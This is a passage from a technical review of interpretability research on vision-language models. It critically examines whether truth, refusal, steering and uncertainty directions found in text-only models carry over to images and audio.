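| Same | HaluEval passages | The same passages | No |
| Same | HaluEval passages | The same passages and a black image | No |
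| Same | PhD descriptions | PhD images | Yes |
| Different | HaluEval passages | RLHF-V images | Yes |
| Different | PhD descriptions and HaluEval passages | PhD and RLHF-V images | Yes |

When the datasets differed, the correlations between Vicuna and the LLaVA models were lower, at about 0.51 to 0.64. These comparisons change the model, the questions and the modality at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the images. Scoring Vicuna on two text datasets would show how much the questions alone contribute.

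Mistral-7B, which is unrelated to Vicuna, had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 with it. The high correlations within model families therefore probably don't come from a general pattern, such as middle layers scoring higher in every model, because that would also produce a substantial correlation between unrelated models. The low correlations don't show that Mistral lacks informative heads, though. Head numbering is arbitrary, so the fifth head of a layer in one model needn't do the same job as the fifth head in a model trained independently.

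A bigger concern is that the wording of the answers may reveal which ones are correct. In the HaluEval examples that Choi and colleagues print, the correct answer is two words long and the hallucinated one is a full sentence of 15 words. If that is typical, a head could score high by detecting the answer's length. In the printed PhD examples, "yes" is always correct for the descriptions and "no" is always correct for the images, so a probe could succeed by detecting the last word. A classifier given only the wording, like Garg's, would show how much of each Truth Score the wording explains.

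### Why the scores might be preserved

Choi and colleagues explain the similarity within families by how little the weights change. They measured the change with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between two matrices:

‖A − B‖ = √(Σ (a − b)²)

Averaged over layers and heads, the distance between weights was about 0.03 for Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants, and about 1.01 for Vicuna and Mistral. A head whose weights barely change probably keeps its function and position, so its Truth Score should stay about the same.

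This explanation is plausible, but one supporting detail is weak. The weights changed most in the early layers, and Choi and colleagues note that 16 of the top 20 heads (80%) in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31, where the weights changed less. But those layers contain 69% of all the heads, so about 14 of the 20 would be there by chance. Choi and colleagues also report the weight changes only for the LLaVA models. A model such as Qwen3-VL, whose backbone received much more additional training, may have changed more.

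Other work suggests that learning to handle images leaves the processing of text largely intact. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares Qwen-2.5 and Mistral text models with their vision-trained versions on a shape-counting task that is trivial from a picture but hard from a list of line coordinates. Given the coordinates, the vision-trained models did no better than the text models, and probes found no more visual structure in their representations of the text. A truth direction fitted on text therefore has a good chance of still working on text after the model becomes a VLM, but this doesn't show whether the VLM also uses that direction for pictures.

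### Equal scores can hide different directions

A Truth Score measures how well a head's output separates correct from hallucinated answers, but not the direction along which it separates them. Suppose three heads score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 in both a text model and its VLM descendant, so the correlation between the two models' scores is 1. The best head may still separate the answers along perpendicular directions in the two models, and a frozen text probe would then be right 50% of the time on the VLM. If the direction is reversed in the VLM, the head still scores 0.9 because the researchers train a new probe for each model, but the frozen text probe is right 10% of the time.

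Different directions can be equally informative even within one text-only model. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports probes for answer correctness on several text tasks in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and only well-aligned pairs transferred between tasks. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Cosine similarity can also understate how similarly two probes rank cases, but the failed transfers don't depend on that measure.

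Choi and colleagues did compare the probes' directions in one experiment, but between Vicuna and Mistral, which are unrelated and both text-only. They treated each head's probe weights as a point in space and looked for the rotation that best maps Vicuna's points onto Mistral's. If X_A and X_B hold the two models' centred and normalised weights, one row per head, the rotation is:

R = U Vᵀ, where U Σ Vᵀ = X_Aᵀ X_B

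The right-hand equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch. R keeps the rotations and drops the stretch. Choi and colleagues then used Vicuna's probes to score Mistral's heads and compared the results with Mistral's own Truth Scores. The correlation was 0.10 without the rotation and 0.31 with it. They conclude that unrelated models partly share a notion of truthfulness but express it in different coordinates. Because they fitted the rotation to Mistral's own probes, however, the rotated weights already contain information about truth in Mistral. (The detector that Duan and colleagues moved between VLMs also needed an alignment step.)

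The same data would allow a direct test of inheritance. Choi and colleagues have probes trained on the outputs of Vicuna's heads for PhD's descriptions, and they have the outputs of LLaVA's heads for PhD's images. They would only need to apply the Vicuna probes to the LLaVA outputs without retraining. PhD suits this test because each description contradicts its image, so an answer that is correct for the description is wrong for the image. A probe with 90% accuracy on the descriptions would fall to 10% on the images if it detected only the wording, but would stay well above 50% if it detected grounded truth.

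### Amplifying the heads with high scores

To see whether the scores matter for behaviour, Choi and colleagues built TruthProbe, which strengthens heads with high Truth Scores while the model runs. Each layer's attention output becomes:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Concat[g(h, ℓ) · o(h, ℓ)], where g(h, ℓ) = 1 + λ · norm(S)

Here o is the output of head h in layer ℓ, g is its gate, S is its Truth Score, λ sets the strength, and Concat joins the heads' outputs into one vector. (The formula leaves out the layer's small neural network.) For captions, "norm" subtracts the layer's average score. With λ = 6, the gate multiplies a head's output by 1.3 if the head scores 0.05 above average, and by 0.7 if it scores 0.05 below. For POPE, "norm" rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.3, the gates run from 1 to 1.3, so no head gets weaker and attention as a whole gets stronger.

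Choi and colleagues used the text-only models' scores to set the gates in the VLMs. On POPE questions about COCO photographs, the results in percent were:

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9 → 86.7 | 79.1 → 80.1 | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7 → 88.3 | 78.8 → 80.9 | 3.4 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.6 → 88.1 | 78.2 → 79.9 | 3.0 → 3.7 |

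The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other two because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. TruthProbe made these models more likely to say "yes". They correctly identified more of the objects that were present, but they also said "yes" to more objects that were absent, which is the error POPE is meant to measure. On a second set of photographs, the false "yes" rate rose again in all three models, by 0.9 to 3.5 points. A fourth model, the omni-modal version of Qwen2.5, improved from 85.1% to 87.3% on the COCO questions, but the accuracy, recall and F1 score given for its baseline are inconsistent with each other.

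The captions are better evidence that hallucinations decreased. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.0% to 5.4% in LLaVA-1.5, from 6.9% to 4.9% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 6.1% to 5.6% in Qwen2.5-VL, though it rose from 5.3% to 5.9% in the omni-modal model. Gates based on the text model's scores worked better than gates based on the VLM's own scores in both LLaVA models, but worse in the two Qwen models. The text models' scores came from only 292 HaluEval examples, while the VLMs' own scores came from 2,726 examples with images. So a small amount of text data can apparently help locate useful heads in a VLM.

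The control for these results is weak. Choi and colleagues replaced the term λ · norm(S) with random numbers between −1 and 1, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE to 86.1%. But this produces gates between 0 and 2, which disturb the model far more than TruthProbe's gates on POPE, which stay between 1 and 1.3. Shuffling the Truth Scores among the heads would be fairer, because it would keep the size of the gates and change only which heads they strengthen. Choi and colleagues also chose λ and the normalisation on held-out examples for each model, so the method isn't tuned on text alone.

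TruthProbe can't show that a truth direction transfers, even where it works well, because its gates depend only on each head's accuracy. The probe's direction θ doesn't appear in the gate formula. Strengthening a head amplifies whatever it contributes, whether that pushes the model towards a true answer or a false one.

### Steering vectors taken from text-only models

Gan and colleagues, whose "red" vector changed the colour that a VLM reported, did carry directions from text-only models into their VLM descendants. They wrote sentences about four concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. In each sentence they marked an anchor word that expresses the concept. Their most successful method, mean shift, subtracts the average hidden state of the other words from that of the anchor words:

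m = mean(h at anchor words) − mean(h at other words in the same sentences)

They also tried a linear probe that separates the same two groups of words, and an average of relevant features from a sparse autoencoder. They added the resulting vector to the VLM's hidden states at the image tokens, the text tokens or both.

The vectors came from text, but the settings did not. Gan and colleagues tried 16 layers and six strengths on at least 500 visual questions of each type, kept the best combination, and tested it on 150 others. The best results for each model, in percent correct, were:

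| Model | Spatial relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 → 83.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 → 83.3 | 63.3 → 64.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 → 80.7 | 59.3 → 62.0 |

The largest gains are 7.3 points for spatial relations (11 of 150 questions) and 3.3 points for counting (five of 150). Gan and colleagues attribute both to mean shift in their abstract, but the 3.3-point gain came from the sparse autoencoder, and mean shift gained at most 2.7 points on counting. The results on other datasets are more convincing because Gan and colleagues reused the layer and strength they had already chosen. Across five such datasets, mean shift improved accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, while the most effective written instructions improved it by 1.0. Mean shift also raised Idefics3's accuracy at counting simple rendered shapes from 59.8% to 94.0%.

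These vectors represent visual skills rather than truth. The spatial vector separates words about position from other words, and it is the same whether "The cup is left of the plate" is true or false. Adding it may make a model give more weight to positions, but it doesn't indicate which claims about positions are false. Much of the benefit may come from how the model processes the question rather than the picture. In PaliGemma2-3B, mean shift added 7.3 points when Gan and colleagues changed only the text tokens, and 2.7 when they changed only the image tokens.

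Text-derived vectors can also affect how a VLM interprets a picture even when the matching image-derived vectors point in quite different directions. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, computed vectors for six emotions from stories and from images in three VLMs. The story and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding a story vector at the image tokens for a picture of a face shifted the model's interpretation of the emotion about as much as adding an image vector did. A text truth direction could therefore affect answers about images even if it had a low cosine with the image truth direction. However, the story vectors were computed in the finished VLMs, so this result doesn't show what the VLMs inherited from text-only models.

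Some properties carry over less well. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested steering vectors for eight concepts in three models that generate both text and images. In the best model, at middle layers, text vectors were 84% as effective on images as image vectors were, and image vectors were 74% as effective on text as text vectors were. Emotion transferred best. Left versus right mostly failed to transfer, although its vectors were also weak within a single modality. Truth is also a relation, so it may transfer poorly too.

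### Refusal directions and the modality offset

The closest parallel to a truth direction is the refusal direction, which separates requests that a model refuses from requests that it accepts. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether refusal directions from written prompts could make VLMs refuse harmful images. Like the mass-mean direction, theirs is a difference of means, here between refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones at the prompt's final token. They then strengthened each hidden state's component along that direction:

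h′ = h + α (h · d) d

Here d is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. The formula pushes the model towards refusing if h · d is positive and towards accepting if it is negative.

The refusal direction partly carried over. When D'Incà and colleagues asked three VLMs to caption safe and unsafe images, steering at most layers made the models refuse the unsafe ones more often. But it also made them refuse many safe images, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. The hidden states of images had a large component along the refusal direction whatever the images showed, so steering pushed nearly all of them towards refusal.

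To correct this, D'Incà and colleagues estimated what images have in common by averaging the hidden states for plain, randomly coloured images. They subtracted this average, μ, before measuring the component along the refusal direction:

s = max(0, (h − μ) · d)

Their defence, MARS, steers only when s is above zero, chooses the layer using text data and the plain images, and limits the size of each push. The table shows refusal rates in percent with and without the recentring step:

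| Model | Unsafe images: no steering | Unsafe images: MARS | Safe images: MARS | Safe images: MARS without recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |

Recentring made the largest difference in Molmo2, which refused nearly every safe image without it. But the defence lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of visual reasoning from 50.8% to 38.2%.

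These results suggest that a modality offset can make a threshold fail in real models, as it did in the earlier worked example for truth. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), a safe image's hidden state is (7, 6), and an unsafe one's is (9, 6). Their components along the refusal direction are 7 and 9, both positive, so the steering formula pushes both towards refusal. If the plain images average (8, 6), recentring gives (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the formula pushes only the unsafe image. The two components still differ by 2. Recentring can't change how a linear direction ranks images relative to one another, so it can't raise an AUROC that is low because the direction is wrong.

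D'Incà and colleagues report that recentring also separates safe from unsafe images better, but they measured separation with cosines, which divide by the length of each vector. In the example, the gap between the cosines grows from 0.07 to 2 only because recentring removes the large part that both images share. The better separation is therefore not evidence that recentring uncovers new information about safety.

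The same reasoning applies to truth. When a researcher moves a linear truth probe from text to images, the modality offset changes the average score by:

shift = θ · (μ(image) − μ(text))

As before, the two averages must come from sets of claims with the same proportion of true claims. The shift is zero if the offset is perpendicular to the truth direction, whatever its size. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe can separate image tokens from caption tokens perfectly before the backbone's first layer, so the inputs differ from the start. But in the omni-modal models that Cho and Park studied, the directions for the model's choice among four answers were nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates audio from images. A text probe for truth may therefore need a large correction, as refusal did, or almost none.

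Plain coloured images could provide that correction even if no one knows what share of the claims about real photographs are true. A researcher could set the threshold by averaging over equal numbers of true and false claims about colour, such as "The image is blue" paired with a blue image and then a red one, and then test the frozen text probe on claims about photographs. Claims like "There is a banana in the image" would be unsuitable for setting the threshold because they are false of every plain image, so averaging over them would put it at a typical false claim instead of midway between true and false.

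## Does a model represent the same content alike when it arrives in different modalities?

Vision-language models can often read the same facts from text and from an image of that text, but they may reason less about the facts, or rely on them to a different degree, when they come from the image. A truth probe may therefore do worse on images because of these differences, even if the truth direction is the same. A matched design can start to separate these explanations. The strictest version renders a written question as an image, so both forms contain exactly the same words.

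### Text shown as pixels

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven VLMs the same questions as text and as pictures of black text on a white background. The loss from using pictures varied enormously. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, six of the models had these accuracies in percent:

| Model | Text | Image | Image, transcribed in a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
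| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

For the last column, the model first transcribed the image and then solved the problem from its own transcript. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B did at least as well this way as with the original text, so they could read the images, but they answered differently when given an image instead of text. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per problem when it received text and 32 when it received an image, which leaves little room for multi-step arithmetic.

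A training experiment gave stronger evidence for this explanation. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own worked solutions to text problems, paired them with images of the same problems, and trained the model to produce those solutions from the images. Accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7% even though they left the vision encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have been passing on most of the information the language backbone needed.

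Sun and colleagues also sorted more than 5,000 errors by type. Calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of errors on images and 11.1% on text, while the shares of reasoning and knowledge errors hardly changed. They conclude that images don't impair the model's knowledge or logic. The shares alone can't establish this, because if a model makes more errors overall on images, an unchanged share of reasoning errors means that it makes more of those too.

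Short answers can also explain low scores on text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 19.5% of the written GSM8K problems. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step in every format, and the same model solved 84.4% of a similar set from text and 82.1% from images.

Step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap for every model. On questions whose text the model had transcribed perfectly, van Sprang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still fell from 79.4% to 50.5%, and Phi-4 from 76.5% to 54.5%. Across 15 models and four sets of questions, the share of questions that a model answered identically as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%. The bottom of this range partly reflects weak models, since a model that is nearly guessing will seldom give the same answer three times. The least consistent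 model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, scored 29.5% on written four-option questions, which is close to chance.

The look of the text also matters. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a handwriting font caused the largest losses, although the two models they asked to transcribe it got at most about 6% of words wrong. Similarly, Haller and colleagues found that unusual wording weakens truth signals in text. Sun and colleagues suspect that models struggle with artificial renderings because they rarely saw such images in training. Their results on natural documents only partly support this. All five models they tested on scientific articles did better with page images than with text, but five of six did worse with Wikipedia screenshots.

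### Why simple facts show no gap

Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, looked for a difference in how a model processes text and images of text, and found none for simple facts. They invented statements such as "the Zorblatt device weighs 7 kilograms" so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 24 of these statements at once, as text or as an image of the text, and asked about one. At each layer they applied the logit lens, which uses the model's output matrix to turn a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

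The model answered every question correctly in both formats, and the right answer became readable at depths less than one layer apart. A 3-billion-parameter version gave the same result. Unlike separately trained probes, the lens applies the same readout to both formats. However, it reads out the answer word ("7"), not whether a claim is true. Any correct answer must be readable this way at the last layer, so the informative result is that it first becomes readable at nearly the same depth in both formats.

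Li and Shi could not see the hidden states of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so they compared the models' answers from text and from images. With up to 48 facts on a page, both models were as accurate from a legible image as from text. Deliberately blurring the images reduced accuracy to 15–25%, so the test can detect a real loss. Asked to find and add six numbers, Claude without extended thinking scored 82.5% from text and 100% from images. Li and Shi suggest that the image prompts Claude to write out the numbers before adding them, the reverse of what happened to Qwen3-VL-8B on maths problems.

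The two sets of results are compatible if the tasks differ in how much written working they need. A model can look up one number without any, but a word problem requires it, and a change of format can make the model write more or less. Models also differ, and Qwen2.5-VL was among those that lost little on images in the other two studies. Models can also lose information when they write long answers. When Li and Shi asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review long recordings and papers, it left out about a third of the facts, nearly all of which appeared in its own transcripts of the same sources.

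The finding applies only to content that is already in words. Li and Shi cite a benchmark called CrossMath, in which the arithmetic depends on where numbers sit in a grid. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 12.4 when given an image of the grid and 92.8 when given the grid as a written table. A photograph of a blue banana is even further from written text, because the model must first identify the object and its colour.

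### Where images and text come together

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) included ordinary pictures in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They created matched image and text versions of five tasks, such as counting objects, ordering objects in a scene and judging the mood of a scene. In three VLMs, they searched for each version's circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and individual neurons that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance.

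The image and text circuits shared only about 18% of their components. The overlap was almost zero at the tokens that hold the image or its written counterpart, 12% at the question tokens and 38% at the final token. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question or final-token components between the circuits, it did little harm. Swapping the components that process the image or text itself was as harmful as replacing them with random ones.

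The two circuits are most alike at the final token, where most truth probes are applied. This is encouraging for transfer, but the exchange only changes which components stay active, so it doesn't test whether they write their results along the same direction.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that the hidden states of image tokens come to resemble those of the matching text only gradually, perhaps too late for the question tokens to benefit. To test this, they copied the image tokens' hidden states from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The same procedure usually helped less on text, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the improvement. But they reported the best of many layer combinations, which may inflate the gain.

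Other studies find the resemblance at different layers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports that images and text align almost immediately in Gemma 3. The researchers adjusted an image until its hidden states aligned with a text vector for a concept such as "Jupiter". Even at layer 1, more than half of the images for animals, activities or seasons had recognisable features. *LatentLens* (2026) compares visual tokens with text from every layer, and finds that visual tokens from the earliest layers are most similar to text from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) describes images and text as occupying separate regions in the middle layers and merging by the last ones.

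These findings needn't conflict. Image and text representations can vary along the same directions while a modality offset keeps them in separate regions, and comparing them only at the same layer will miss a match between different layers. A researcher who applies a text probe only to the same layer of the image run could therefore miss a truth direction that both modalities share.

### The same passage can carry different weight

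Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether a passage's format affects whether a model adopts the passage's answer over its own. They asked each of 13 models multiple-choice questions, five times each without evidence, and kept a question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of the same text, and asked the question three more times. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times.

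They summarised the difference between formats as:

G = 100 × (F(image) − F(text)) / (F(image) + F(text))

Here F is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage. If a model follows 50% of the images and 20% of the texts, G is 100 × 30/70, or 43. G is also 43 if the shares are 5% and 2%, so a model that rarely follows either can still have a high score. The table gives G for six of the models on two datasets. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote the contradicting passages, while NQ-Swap uses real passages with the answer replaced.

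| Model | ConflictQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 with Vicuna-7B | −9.2 | −34.2 |

On both ConflictQA and NQ-Swap, nine of the 13 models followed images more often than text, but many of the differences were small. Eight models scored within five points of zero on ConflictQA. Claude followed a ConflictQA passage about 2.5 times as often when it was an image as when it was text, while a LLaVA model followed images only half as often as text on NQ-Swap. When a text and an image supported different answers, the order in which they appeared often determined which one the model followed.

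The preference may depend partly on how a model prepares its images. Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL divide images the way LLaVA does, without changing its weights. Its score on NQ-Swap fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Giving LLaVA images resized by Qwen's rule raised LLaVA's score only to −30.9. LLaVA's way of dividing images may also have made the passages harder for Qwen to read, which would explain part of the change.

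These results make a truth probe's scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model accepts a contradicting passage as an image but rejects it as text. A probe that tracks the model's conclusions will then score the same claim differently in the two formats, even though the claim's grounded truth and the truth direction are the same in both.

### Correctness probes on matched grids

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, trained probes on the same problems presented as images and as text. Each problem has two to eight cards, and each card gives one item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. The model must choose two or three items that fit a budget and several other constraints. The image version shows all the cards in one picture, and the text version lists the same details.

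Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly but solved only 19.8% of the eight-card problems when they were shown as pictures and 33.5% when they were given as text. Most models did better with text, but Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with pictures.

The probes were linear and read the final token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They predicted whether the model's choice would satisfy all the constraints. Averaged over five random ways of splitting the data, their AUROCs for three of the four models were:

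| Model | Four cards: picture | Four cards: text | Eight cards: picture | Eight cards: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Across all four models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the eight-card scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.611 for pictures and from 0.549 to 0.600 for text. The scores for the two formats are similar mainly because the probes did little better than chance on both. The picture scores are also noisy because the models solved only 23 to 50 of the 400 eight-card problems from pictures.

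Dai and colleagues trained a separate probe for each format. Their probing results don't include a test of a picture probe on text or a text probe on pictures, so even identical scores would not show a common direction. Correctness is also an awkward label for such a test because it can change with the format, as when a model solves a problem as text but fails it as a picture.

A second set of probes predicted whether a given card belongs to the only correct solution. This label is better for this purpose because it depends only on the evidence and so, like grounded truth, is the same in both formats. With eight cards, these probes scored between 0.685 and 0.729 on pictures and between 0.698 and 0.747 on text. Researchers could freeze the text probe for each card and apply it to the pictures.

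They would need to check that such a probe isn't just detecting the model's upcoming answer. In Gemma-3-12B's picture runs, the AUROC was about 0.92 for the first of the eight cards and 0.64 for the sixth. One would expect this drop if the final token mostly encodes the beginning of the list the model is about to write.

### An answer code that audio and images have in common

Cho and Park compared hidden-state directions between audio and images. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5, three omni-modal models, which accept text, images and audio. Each model answered 1,815 multiple-choice questions twice, once with an audio clip and once with an image that carried equivalent information. The question and the four lettered options were the same both times. The two answers differed on 23% to 70% of questions, depending on the model and the kind of task.

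To find where a model holds its answer, Cho and Park trained a linear probe to predict the letter that the model chose. They trained it on audio and image runs together, using the hidden state from which the model picks the letter. The probe has one weight vector for each of the four letters. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so only three independent differences matter. The weight vectors therefore define a three-dimensional answer subspace, and any hidden state h splits into two parts:

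h = QQᵀh + r

The three columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The first term is the part of h inside the subspace, and r is the rest of h.

In the last layer, the part inside the subspace was enough to recover the chosen letter in 94% to 100% of cases. When Cho and Park rearranged the options, the decoded letter matched the model's new choice at least 95% of the time. The subspace therefore carries the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. When the audio and image answers differ, at least one must be wrong, yet the probe recovered both about equally well.

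Cho and Park then trained a second probe to predict whether the two answers would differ. For each question, its input joined the r from the audio run, the r from the image run and the difference between them. Two directions held nearly all of the probe's predictive information. A probe limited to these two directions had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on agreements and its accuracy on disagreements) of 64% to 72%, compared with 50% to 65% for a probe limited to the answer subspace.

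The answer subspace still contains the information, since decoding both letters and comparing them would reveal nearly every disagreement. But a linear probe only adds up its inputs, so it can't check whether two letters are the same. The two-dimensional subspace may instead reflect something that makes disagreement more likely, such as the difficulty of the question. Using it requires both runs, so it can't predict a disagreement.

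The predictive subspace, like the answer subspace, is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates audio from images. Its cosines with that direction were between 0.02 and 0.06, and the answer subspace's were between 0.01 and 0.07. These values are close to chance, since a random direction in 3,600 dimensions typically has a cosine of about √(3/3600), or 0.03, with a random three-dimensional subspace. Cho and Park also report that removing the average modality offset changed the second probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because a constant shift leaves a linear probe's ranking unchanged.

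To test what each subspace does, they steered the models at about three-quarters of their depth:

h′ = h + αBδ

B contains the directions of the chosen subspace, δ selects a direction within it, and α sets the size of the push. They measured α in standard deviations, based on how much hidden states normally vary within that subspace. With α at 40, the share of answers that changed was:

| Subspace | Answers changed |
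|---|---|
| Answer | 83% to 100% |
| Predictive of disagreement | 0% to 5% |
| Random, two-dimensional | 0.5% to 9% |

Pushing along the answer subspace in an earlier layer, before the answer was readable, changed at most 3% of answers. As Tiwari and colleagues found in a text model, a direction that a probe can read may have little effect on the output.

Pushes in the answer subspace change more answers than pushes in the predictive subspace, but the difference is far smaller than the table suggests, because hidden states vary much more within the answer subspace. For Qwen2.5-Omni on one of the two tasks, a standard deviation was 7.24 in the answer subspace and 0.84 in the predictive one, so the same α gave a push nearly nine times as large in the answer subspace. When the pushes were similar in absolute size, one of about 36 in the answer subspace (α = 5) changed 9% of answers, and one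 of about 34 in the predictive subspace (α = 40) changed 1.5%.

In the last experiment, Cho and Park took questions on which the audio and image answers agreed. Pushing only one of the two runs along the answer subspace made the answers disagree on 77% to 100% of questions, compared with 5% to 25% when both runs got the same push. The high rate for one-sided pushes almost follows from the earlier test, since changing only one of two matching answers makes them differ. The experiment shows that misaligned answer states are enough to produce disagreement, but not that ordinary disagreements begin this way.

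The second result is more relevant to whether modalities share a representation. Pushes of this size change most answers, so if the two runs still agree afterwards, the same vector has usually moved both to the same new letter. This is good evidence that audio and images share a code for the answer late in the model. But the effect requires extreme pushes. At α = 5 or below, pushing both runs created more disagreement than pushing one.

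The experiment did not include text among the modalities it compared, so it can't show whether a model represents written and visual evidence in the same way. Answer letters are also especially easy to represent alike across modalities, because every run has to end in one of the same four output tokens. A model that judges a claim while describing a scene need not output "true" or "false", so its output doesn't require it to represent truth in the same way for text and images.

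## Do uncertainty signals carry over to visual questions?

Researchers have found signals of uncertainty about visual questions in vision-language models, but they used visual data to find them. Nobody appears to have tested whether the best-known uncertainty direction from text also works on images. A signal that detects uncertainty from one source can also miss uncertainty from another.

### Three sources of doubt

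Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a banana on a kitchen table. "I'm not sure" could be the right reply to each of these questions, for a different reason:

| Question | Source of doubt | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "What is inside the closed cupboard?" | The image lacks the answer | Another photograph |
| "What does the small sticker say?" | The image holds the answer, but the model reads it poorly | A sharper photograph |
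| "When did growers first export this variety?" | The model recognises the banana but does not know the fact | A reference work |

The three kinds of doubt depend on different information, so a single direction may not cover them all. Blur may leave a trace in the visual tokens before the model has processed the question. An answer is missing when the picture doesn't show what the question asks about. Whether a fact is missing depends on what the model learned in training, and the picture matters only for identifying the subject. A direction for "my answer will probably be wrong" could still exist as a sum of separate signals.

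Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated some of these cases in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They asked four VLMs factual questions about pictures of landmarks, celebrities, animals and plants. For each question, they checked whether the model recognised the subject, whether it answered correctly and, if not, whether naming the subject in the question fixed the error. They trained a separate probe to predict each of these three outcomes. Visual tokens were most informative about recognition, while hidden states near the end of the prompt better predicted whether the answer would be right. No probe was good at predicting whether naming the subject would help.

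One of the labels used by Vo and colleagues is flawed because a probe could predict it by detecting image damage, without any information about what the model failed to read. To create unreadable images, they blurred and compressed photographs until the model stopped recognising the subject. They compared these with undamaged photographs of subjects the model had never recognised.

### Verbal uncertainty as a direction in text

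Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied verbal uncertainty in three text-only models in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt a reply expresses, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more of it than "Bournemouth". They took the questions that a model answered with the most and the least hedging, and subtracted the mean hidden state of the least-hedged group from that of the most-hedged group. Adding this vector made all three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A vector from one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

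A language model's wording doesn't always reflect how uncertain it is. Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how much the answers differed in meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and how unsure the answers sounded ranged from 0.59 on one dataset to 0.05 on another. They then steered the model to hedge more when its answers varied. Averaged over three datasets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32% of questions to 22%, while refusals rose from 19% to 28% and correct answers fell by two percentage points.

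*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar effect in another text model, Qwen3-4B, and presents it as confirmation of a linear dimension. But that experiment strengthened 20 uncertainty features at once, so it doesn't show that one direction is enough to produce the effect.

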